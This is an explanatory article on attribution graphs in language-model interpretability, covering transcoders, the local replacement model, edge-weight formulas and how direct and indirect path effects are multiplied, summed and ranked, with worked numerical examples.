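# Attribution graphs: splitting a feature's effect on a language model's output into direct and indirect paths

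## Language models, features and the difference between direct and indirect effects

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one piece of its output. Its nodes are mostly features, units inside the model that tend to represent something a person can recognise, such as the city of Dallas or the idea of a capital. Each edge has a weight that measures how strongly one feature increased or decreased another's activity. Multiplying the weights along each route from a feature to the output splits the feature's effect into a direct part and parts that pass through other features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that people can follow.

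### From prompt to next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and produces new text one token at a time. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Explaining why a model wrote "Austin" therefore means explaining why the logit for "Austin" was higher than the logits for other tokens.

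Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds of entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then travels through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

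$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the layer's two components, attention and the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"). After the last layer, one more matrix reads the logits off the stream.

The residual stream is a shared channel that layers read from and write to, and it does no processing itself. Whatever layer 3 writes is still there for layer 20 to read unless a layer in between cancels it. An early component can therefore affect the output without acting through later ones, so it makes sense to speak of a direct effect even in a network dozens of layers deep.

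An MLP layer works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector at that position by a matrix to get an input for each of its neurons. A nonlinear function then determines how strongly each neuron responds, and a second matrix turns the responses into a vector that the layer adds back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues count about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters in these layers.

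Attention heads move information between positions, and each head does two separable jobs. Its query-key part settles where to look: it compares the current position with the earlier ones and gives each a weight, and these weights make up the head's attention pattern. Its output-value part settles what the head copies from those places and in what form the copy arrives. With attention pattern $A$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

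$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_O W_V$ is a fixed matrix. All the nonlinearity sits in $A$. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment: run the model once and record the attention patterns, then run it again and force the patterns to their recorded values. In a model made only of attention layers (and leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer), the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. Attribution graphs rely on the same trick. Its cost is that they can show what information moved from one position to another while leaving out why the model looked there.

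### Neurons and features

The neuron would be the natural unit for such an explanation, and researchers had some success in vision models with neurons that respond to recognisable things. Neurons in language models proved harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and we learn little about what the model was doing from the fact that one fired.

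The usual explanation for neurons that have no single meaning is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network that stores more features than that must let some of their directions overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, because two features that are each rarely active will seldom be active together. Neurons could also lack a single meaning because the network keeps its features perfectly separate, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful neurons.

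A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find those directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary of the same name, found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the model's state activates the feature, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature writes, scaled by its activation. Only a small fraction of the features are active at once. In the dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues later trained, which had hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of features, on the order of a hundred were active per token.

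People name a feature by looking at the texts on which it activates, so "the Dallas feature" is shorthand for a unit that responds mostly to mentions of Dallas. The name is a human judgement, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the notion of a feature itself "remains fuzzy". Shi and colleagues warn that a feature may fit its description well even if the network doesn't use it.

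The case against neurons has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how the open model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept about 200 MLP neurons as they were and set the rest to their average values, and the model's preference for the right form barely changed. This circuit is about as compact as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons are about as readable as learned features at their strongest activations, but less readable when weaker activations are included. Polysemanticity is real, but it is worst where a neuron is only mildly active.

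### Re-describing a state and imitating a computation

Attribution graphs usually take their features from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, write the two side by side. Both compute feature activations from a vector $x$ by

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E),$$

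where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and both then form an output $W_D f$. The autoencoder's training minimises

$$\|x - W_D f\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $x$, and the second penalises any feature activation, which keeps most features at zero. For a transcoder, $x$ is the input to an MLP layer, and the target in the first term is the layer's output, $y$.

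An autoencoder gives a new description of a model's state, while a transcoder learns to do an MLP layer's job and can therefore replace it. To learn how an autoencoder feature just before an MLP layer affects one just after it, a researcher has to go through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds only for that input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives a later feature on one prompt. This result doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish feature could fire on another prompt without activating it. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the link between two features at the same position is a fixed number, which the researcher computes from the weights and multiplies by the earlier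 feature's activation.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The more serious worry is that a transcoder only imitates the original MLP, so it makes errors, and even when its output is right, it may compute that output differently from the MLP.

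### Direct, indirect and mediated effects

The distinction between direct and indirect effects is much older than language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells a classic example about a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself makes thrombosis more likely. So the pill may raise the risk directly, through its own chemistry, and lower it indirectly, by preventing pregnancy, which is called the mediator. If a trial only compares women who take the pill with women who don't, it measures the total effect, which could be near zero even if the direct and indirect effects were both large.

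To isolate the direct effect, one holds the mediator fixed and checks whether the pill still makes a difference. The indirect effect cannot be isolated this way, because holding other things fixed never blocks the direct path. In a linear system, one can find the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, and the answer does not depend on the level at which the mediator was fixed. In a nonlinear system it can depend on that level, so the direct effect needs a more careful definition. This is why Ameisen and colleagues make the interactions between features linear for the prompt under study. The linearity holds only for single steps. Ge and colleagues point out that in their own graphs a feature in the middle of a path can still switch on or off, so an effect that runs through it need not be linear from end to end.

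Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, an unfinished sentence ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A "Dallas" feature could raise the logit for "Austin" directly, through a learned association between the two cities. It could also act indirectly by activating a mediating feature, "Texas", which then raises the logit for "Austin" in combination with features for the word "capital". The relative size of the two effects matters because the direct path looks like a memorised shortcut, while the indirect path looks like reasoning in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model uses both paths at once.

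A path is direct if it runs through no other feature, even if it passes through attention heads. The "Dallas" feature, for example, is active at the token "Dallas", but the model makes its prediction at the token "is", so an attention head has to carry the information across. Ameisen and colleagues call such a path attention-direct, and they call a path residual-direct when the residual stream alone connects the two features. Pearl's definition also depends on which variables are included. He calls an effect direct if no other variable *in the model* mediates it, where "model" means the analyst's causal diagram. If the diagram leaves out pregnancy, everything the pill does becomes direct. An attribution graph would go wrong differently if the transcoder had never learned a "Texas" feature. The missing contribution would end up in an error node, which collects whatever the features fail to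 reproduce. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph would not show the two-step path.

Any such decomposition raises three questions. How does one split a feature's effect into parts that add up to the whole? What have the splits shown so far about how models compute their answers? Would another method, with different features or a different rule for assigning credit, give the same split? The last question is hard to settle because nobody has a list of a trained model's true features to check the answer against.

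### Where the method came from

Attribution graphs derive partly from causal analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" to the study of language models. It treated neurons and other components as mediators between input and output, and studied gender bias by intervening on the input.

The other line is algebraic, and attribution graphs owe more to it. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with attention layers and no MLPs. Such a model is a product with one factor per layer, and multiplying the product out gives a sum with one term per path from input to output. They called this path expansion. For a single layer, with $W_E$ the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the matrix that reads off the logits, the sum is

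$$\text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

The left-hand factor in each term acts across token positions, and the identity, $\text{Id}$, leaves information at its original position. Elhage and colleagues named the first term the direct path, on which a token's vector passes along the stream to the output unchanged. This path can express only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is the contribution of one attention head $h$. A second layer adds terms in which one head's output feeds into another, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with depth.

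The expansion did not cover the MLP layers, because their nonlinearity cannot be multiplied out into separate terms. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness of their work. They thought the clearest way forward was to find individually interpretable neurons, which they had mostly failed to do.

In 2024, Ge and colleagues used transcoders to build graphs for GPT-2 Small in which every edge is linear when attention is held fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues also used transcoders that year to trace paths backwards from a feature. They found the earlier features that contributed most to it, repeated the search from each of those, and merged the resulting paths into a graph. They trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

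The attribution graphs of March 2025 follow essentially the same logic, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The main changes were transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, and error nodes that account for the difference between the imitation and the original model on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method largely on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. Because the graphs describe the imitation, Lindsey and colleagues treat each one as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features in the original and observing the effect on its output.

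## How a prompt is turned into a graph of linear effects

To build attribution graphs, researchers train a transcoder once for a given model, then build a version of the model around the transcoder's features for each prompt. In this version, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so each edge has a single well-defined weight. Ameisen and colleagues described the full method in March 2025, and later implementations follow it closely.

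### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. In the older per-layer transcoder, or PLT, a feature writes only to its own layer. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

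$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right).$$

(From here on, $a$ stands for feature activations instead of the output of attention.) Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is the encoder vector of one feature, and its dot product with the stream is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so it removes weak positive values that ordinary ReLU keeps.

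The CLT then imitates $y^\ell$, the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The imitation of the tenth MLP therefore draws on features from layers 1 to 10. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so it can write in one direction at layer 5 and in another at layer 12. These separate vectors make the CLT large. The 18-layer research model has 17 MLPs, so a feature at the first MLP has 17 decoder vectors, a feature at the last has one, and the average is nine.

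Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

As before, one loss penalises errors and the other penalises activity. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the activity penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly it rises. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature is penalised hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. The L1 penalty of older transcoders keeps growing with the activation, which also pushes down activations that should be strong. $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The penalty includes its length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening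 the CLT's decoder vectors to compensate.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. These errors are too large to ignore, so the graph has to account for them.

Training is the most compute-intensive part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. They estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that training a CLT with about a million features for a smaller model, Llama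 3.2 1B, took 17 hours on eight H100s. The recorded activations used in that run would have filled about 20 terabytes of disk, but compression reduced this to about 4.

### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

The obvious way to use a trained CLT is to replace every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model, and it can run on any prompt. They tested it on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's half the time. Errors compound because once an early layer is slightly off, later features receive input from a residual stream unlike any in their training.

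A model that agrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular output. So for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they put the features in place of the MLPs, as before, and fix the attention patterns at their recorded values. They do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the stream's vector before a layer reads it. A denominator depends on the whole vector, so if one feature wrote more strongly, every other feature would count for less. Holding the denominator constant removes this interaction. Finally, at every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$ they add the error

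$$\varepsilon_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat{y}_c^\ell,$$

which is the difference between what the MLP wrote on this prompt and what the features reconstruct.

On that prompt, the local replacement model exactly matches the original at every layer and in its logits. Both models start with the same token vectors. If their streams agree going into a layer, attention produces the same output in both, because the original computed the recorded patterns and denominators from that same stream. The features have the same activations as when the researcher measured the error, so the reconstruction plus the error equals the MLP's true output. The streams therefore also agree after the layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. If one word of the prompt changes, the match is no longer guaranteed, because the recorded values come from the old prompt.

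This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. If the transcoder's features never fired, the error terms would hold the entire output of every MLP, and the rebuilt model would still give "Austin" exactly the right probability. Good reconstruction wouldn't show that they do either. A CLT feature at layer 3 fixes its contribution to all later MLP outputs at once, whereas each MLP in the original model computes its output from the residual stream at that layer, including what the MLPs in between have added.

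Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. Researchers can test whether the replacement model's mechanisms match those of the original model by making the same change in both and comparing the responses. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

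### Four kinds of node

The graph describes the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node, which differ mathematically in the vector each uses to read from the residual stream and the vector each writes to it.

| Node | What it stands for | Reads with | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one token of the prompt | nothing | the token's embedding vector |
| Feature | one feature active at one position | its encoder vector | its decoder vectors, times its activation |
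| Error | what the features miss in one MLP's output at one position | nothing | the error vector |
| Output | the logit of one candidate next token | the token's unembedding vector, minus the average one | nothing |

A feature has one node for each position where it is active, so a feature that is inactive on the prompt has none. Input nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the model precedes them. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, because each error is a recorded constant that the method cannot trace further back.

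An unembedding vector is the direction in the final stream that raises a token's logit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) subtract the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary from each token's vector. This removes any effect that raises all logits equally, since such an effect leaves the probabilities unchanged. An edge into "Austin" then measures only how much more the source raises the logit of "Austin" than the average logit. They create output nodes for the most likely tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to ten nodes.

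### The weight of an edge

Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$ and the same or a later position $c_t$. The weight of the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

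The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The target's encoder vector, $W_{\text{enc},t}$, is the direction in the stream that raises the target's pre-activation. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$, a matrix of derivatives, maps this vector back to the direction at the source's position and layer $\ell$ that would raise the target. The dot product of that direction with the source's decoder vector is how much one unit of source activity raises the target through layer $\ell$.

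The formula includes a sum because a CLT feature writes to several layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same formula and explains that each of these contributions may influence the target separately. For a PLT, the sum has only one term. Multiplying by the activation $a_s$ converts the effect per unit of activation into the effect on this prompt. Activations are never negative, so a negative edge always means the source pushes the target down.

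The triangle on $J$ indicates that the derivative treats certain quantities as constants. Ameisen and colleagues do this by applying stop-gradients, which make the derivative ignore how a value depends on earlier ones, to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. Treating the patterns and denominators as constants makes the effect linear, and blocking the derivative at the MLP outputs makes it direct. An ordinary derivative would also pass through every MLP between source and target, mixing the source's own effect with the effects of all the features it activated along the way.

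Everything between the two features is linear, so $A_{s \to t}$ is also how much the target's pre-activation would fall if we set the source to zero and held every other feature at its current value. This is a direct effect in Pearl's sense, with all the other features as mediators. Hanna and Ameisen call the weights exact, given the model's attention patterns and denominators. They are exact for the local replacement model, and how well they describe the original model depends on the transcoder.

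### One edge contains many routes

An edge marked "direct" is already a sum over many routes through the original model. At each layer between source and target, information can stay where it is in the residual stream or pass through an attention head, which may move it to a later position. The Jacobian is the sum over all the ways of combining these steps:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell_s \to c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \prod_i \pi_i.$$

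Each $p$ is a path from the source feature to the target feature, and each $\pi_i$ is one step on it. A step along the residual stream is the identity matrix. A step through head $h$ from position $c_i$ to position $c_{i+1}$ is $\alpha^h_{c_i \to c_{i+1}}\, OV_h$, where $\alpha$ is the recorded attention weight between the two positions and $OV_h$ is the head's fixed matrix $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues worked out this path expansion for models without MLPs, and here it is applied to the paths between two features.

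The number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers between source and target. Suppose a model has ten heads per layer, and source and target lie five layers apart on neighbouring tokens. At one of the five layers, one of the ten heads must move the information to the next token. At each of the other four, the information can stay at the same token in eleven ways, through the residual stream or through any of the ten heads attending to its own position. A single edge therefore covers $5 \times 10 \times 11^4$, or more than 730,000, routes. Most of them will carry very little, because every step through a head multiplies by an attention weight that is at most 1 and often close to zero.

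Routes can also offset each other. For example, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 might reach a later feature through two heads. One head attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.5, and the vector it copies has a dot product of 0.6 with the later feature's encoder vector. The other attends with weight 0.1, and its dot product is −1. The routes contribute 0.30 and −0.10 per unit of activation, so $w$ is 0.20 and the edge weight is 0.8. The graph shows only this total, not the separate contributions of +1.2 and −0.4. A weak edge can therefore mean that two features are only weakly connected, or that strong connections between them offset each other on this prompt.

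When source and target share a position, one of the routes is residual-direct. Apart from the normalisation factor, its weight per unit of activation is a fixed number:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle.$$

Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. In principle, virtual weights could map the model independently of any prompt, but they suffer from interference. Millions of features share the same stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, which may be large even if the two features are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. An attribution graph avoids much of this interference because a source feature that is inactive on the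 prompt has $a_s = 0$ and drops out, but the graph holds only for that prompt.

### What the incoming edges add up to

Since all the steps into a feature are linear, its pre-activation $h_t$ is the sum of the weights on its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t},$$

where $s$ runs over all the input, error and feature nodes that can reach $t$. (The displayed formula in *Circuit Tracing* has $w$ in this sum, but the edge weights it refers to are the $A$ values.) JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, so for an active feature the sum is also its activation. If the incoming edges of a "Texas" feature add up to 5 and the one from "Dallas" is worth 3, then "Dallas" directly supplied three-fifths of its activity on this prompt.

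The equation needs a correction when the transcoder or the model has biases, constants that a layer adds whatever its input. The equations of Ameisen and colleagues leave biases out, but many transcoders have them in both encoder and decoder. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, work out the general case:

$$h_t - b_t^{\text{eff}} = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

The effective bias $b_t^{\text{eff}}$ is the target's own encoder bias plus whatever constants elsewhere, such as the decoder biases of earlier layers, contribute to the target through the frozen model. Mazur and colleagues keep the decoder biases separate from the error nodes so that the error nodes show only what the transcoder failed to capture, though combining them would be mathematically equivalent. Anyone who overlooks the effective bias will find a gap between a feature's activity and the sum of its edges, and may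 wrongly blame missing features.

The sum also holds only for a complete graph. Once a researcher removes nodes or small edges, the two sides are no longer equal, and Mazur and colleagues use the difference to measure how much was lost from the graph.

The edges of a complete graph fully account for the pre-activations on the recorded run. Predictions that use these edges for a changed run fail once a feature crosses its activation threshold, which is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model.

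### One backward pass per target

Deep-learning software can evaluate the edge formula without listing every route, even though a graph can have millions of edges and each contains a vast number of routes. It computes derivatives by working backwards through the network, and a single backward pass adds up all the routes into one target.

Hanna and Ameisen describe how to compute all of a target's incoming edges in one backward pass. They take the target's encoder vector (or, for an output node, its centred unembedding vector), insert it as a gradient where the target reads the residual stream, and run the backward pass with the stop-gradients in place. This yields a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position. The weight of a source's edge is the dot product of what the source writes and the gradient at the same place. They repeat this for each target.

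The number of backward passes thus grows with the number of active features, not the number of pairs. At a hundred active features per token, a 30-token prompt has about 3,000 feature nodes and needs about as many backward passes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this with earlier methods. Some researchers set each feature to zero in turn and reran the model, which took one forward pass per feature and required a lot of compute even for small models. Others estimated the effects from gradients, which was faster but less accurate. With transcoders and frozen nonlinearities, the gradient gives the direct effect exactly.

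Long prompts still produce too many nodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively, starting from the output and always expanding the feature that so far appears to influence it most. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 feature nodes. With that limit, building a graph takes seconds for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. The raw graph is still far too dense to read, so researchers prune it.

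### An open-source library and an extension to images

Hanna and Ameisen built their graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed as fellows at Anthropic. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes the graph, prunes it and displays it in a browser, where users can label features and group similar ones. Users can also change a feature's activation and observe the effect on the model's output. They can attribute from any function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens, which is useful for investigating why a model preferred one answer to another.

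The library doesn't train transcoders, so the models it supports depend on which transcoders others have published. Hanna and colleagues reported support for models of up to 14 billion parameters in November 2025, when the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page also lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk until it needs them. Gemma 2 2B therefore fits on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, and people without one can build graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

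Mazur and colleagues extended the construction beyond language models to FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates an image by removing noise over several steps and keeps text and image in separate streams that interact through attention. They trained a transcoder for each layer and stream, with the current denoising step as an extra input. An image model has no next token to explain, so each graph traces the causes of one feature at one layer, position and step. Because the frozen attention patterns connect the two streams, the usual edge formula also gives the weights of edges from text features to image features. The graphs reproduced a shift known from other research, in which the prompt drives the early steps and the emerging image drives the later ones. The graphs are slow to build, at about 40 minutes on an H100 for 1,000 backward passes. Because they cover only the first 16 of the model's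 57 blocks, Mazur and colleagues had to judge a feature's effect on the finished picture by changing the feature and generating the image again.

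## How paths are multiplied, added and ranked

An edge weight measures a single step from one feature to the next, but many explanations involve two or more steps, such as the claim that "Dallas" raises the logit for "Austin" by way of "Texas". To quantify such a claim, researchers multiply the weights along each path and add the results. Signed path effects keep track of whether each step raises or lowers its target, and they add up to the source's total effect. Unsigned influence ignores the sign of each step, and software uses it to rank nodes and choose which ones to display. On the same graph, the two methods can give very different figures for how much of an effect is direct.

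### The effect of a single path

Suppose a feature $s$ acts on a target $t$ through one mediating feature $m$, and $s$ becomes more active by a small amount $\delta$. The pre-activation of $m$ rises by $\delta\, w_{s \to m}$, where $w$ is the effect per unit of activation. If $m$ is above its JumpReLU threshold, its activation rises by the same amount. The pre-activation of $t$ then rises by $\delta\, w_{s \to m} w_{m \to t}$. A smooth activation function would multiply the change by its slope at $m$, which varies with the input, but for an active JumpReLU feature the slope is always 1. The same reasoning works for any number of mediating features, so the signed effect of a path $p$ is

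$$E(p) = a_s \prod_{(i \to j)\, \in\, p} w_{i \to j}.$$

The source's activation is the only activation in this formula. The edge weights in a finished graph, $A_{i \to j} = a_i w_{i \to j}$, each include the activation of the feature the edge leaves, so multiplying them along a path also multiplies in the activation of every mediating feature. An effect of 1.6 that passes through a feature with activation 2 would come out as 3.2. Dividing each edge into a mediating feature by that feature's activation corrects the product. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a language model's knowledge, defines two-step attribution as the product of two one-step scores, summed over all the nodes in between. With raw edge weights as the scores, that sum would not be the signed effect.

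An inactive feature has a slope of zero, so no path runs through it. This can hide part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognises the person or thing in a question. The model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out unless a researcher adds them by hand.

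### Four paths and their sum

In a small invented example of how paths combine, a source $s$ has activation 2 and can reach a target $t$ directly or through two mediating features, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The weights per unit of activation are 0.3 from $s$ to $t$, 0.8 from $s$ to $m_1$, 0.5 from $s$ to $m_2$, 0.5 from $m_1$ to $m_2$, 1.0 from $m_1$ to $t$, and −0.6 from $m_2$ to $t$. Here $s$ could represent "Dallas", $m_1$ "Texas", $t$ the logit for "Austin", and $m_2$ a feature that promotes some other city and so lowers the logit for "Austin".

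| Path | Calculation | Effect | Net share | Gross share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s \to t$ | 2 × 0.3 | 0.60 | 54% | 18% |
| $s \to m_1 \to t$ | 2 × 0.8 × 1.0 | 1.60 | 143% | 49% |
| $s \to m_2 \to t$ | 2 × 0.5 × (−0.6) | −0.60 | −54% | 18% |
| $s \to m_1 \to m_2 \to t$ | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.6) | −0.48 | −43% | 15% |
| All paths | | 1.12 | 100% | 100% |

If the activation of $s$ were set to zero in the local replacement model, the pre-activation of $t$ would fall by the total, 1.12, provided that $m_1$ and $m_2$ both stayed above their thresholds.

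Listing paths by hand is possible with four of them but not with the number in a real graph. Matrix multiplication adds them up without a list. Let $W$ be the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $w_{i \to j}$. Each entry of $W^2$ is then a sum over all two-step paths between two nodes, each entry of $W^3$ is a sum over all three-step paths, and so on. The total effect of $s$ on $t$ is

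$$a_s \left[\, W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots \right]_{t,s} = a_s \left[ (I - W)^{-1} - I \right]_{t,s}.$$

In the example, the three powers contribute 0.3, 0.5 and −0.24 per unit of activation. They sum to 0.56, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 1.12 again.

An infinite series of this kind usually converges only under some condition, and *SCAN* requires the matrix to have a norm below 1. An attribution graph doesn't need this condition because every edge leads from an earlier layer to a later one, so the graph has no loops and every path is finite. In the 18-layer research model, which has 17 layers of features, the longest path from a prompt token to a logit has 18 edges. All powers of the matrix above the 18th are therefore zero, and the formula is exact however large the weights are.

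### Net and gross shares

The table shows each path's share of the total effect in two ways. A path's net share is its effect divided by the signed total, so the direct path's net share is $0.60 / 1.12$, or 54%. A path's gross share is the absolute value of its effect divided by the sum of all four absolute values. That sum is 3.28, so the direct path's gross share is 18%.

Net shares have the advantage of adding up to the effect that reaches the target, but unlike ordinary proportions, they can be negative or exceed 100%. The path through $m_1$ alone has a net share of 143% because its effect is larger than the total. The two paths through $m_2$ have negative shares because they offset part of that effect.

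Net shares also become unstable when positive and negative paths nearly cancel. If the weight from $m_2$ to $t$ were −1.2 instead of −0.6, the total would shrink to 0.04 and the direct path's net share would be 1,500%. At −1.3, the total would be −0.14 and the net share −429%. The direct path contributes 0.60 in all cases, and its gross share only falls from 14% to 13% between weights of −1.2 and −1.3.

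Gross shares always lie between 0 and 100%, and the same matrix formula gives the gross total for a large graph if one uses the absolute values of the weights. Their weakness is that, unlike net totals, they depend on how finely one divides the effect. Each edge is already a net sum over many routes through attention heads, and splitting it into those routes would give a larger gross total. A dictionary that divided $m_1$ into two features with opposing effects on $t$ would also raise the gross total, even if their combined effect on $t$ stayed the same.

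### Influence

For ranking nodes, Ameisen and colleagues use neither of these shares. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and then scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}.$$

They sum over paths with the same kind of series as before:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

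The entry $B_{t,s}$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$ through paths of every length. If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence on the output is its average influence on them, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

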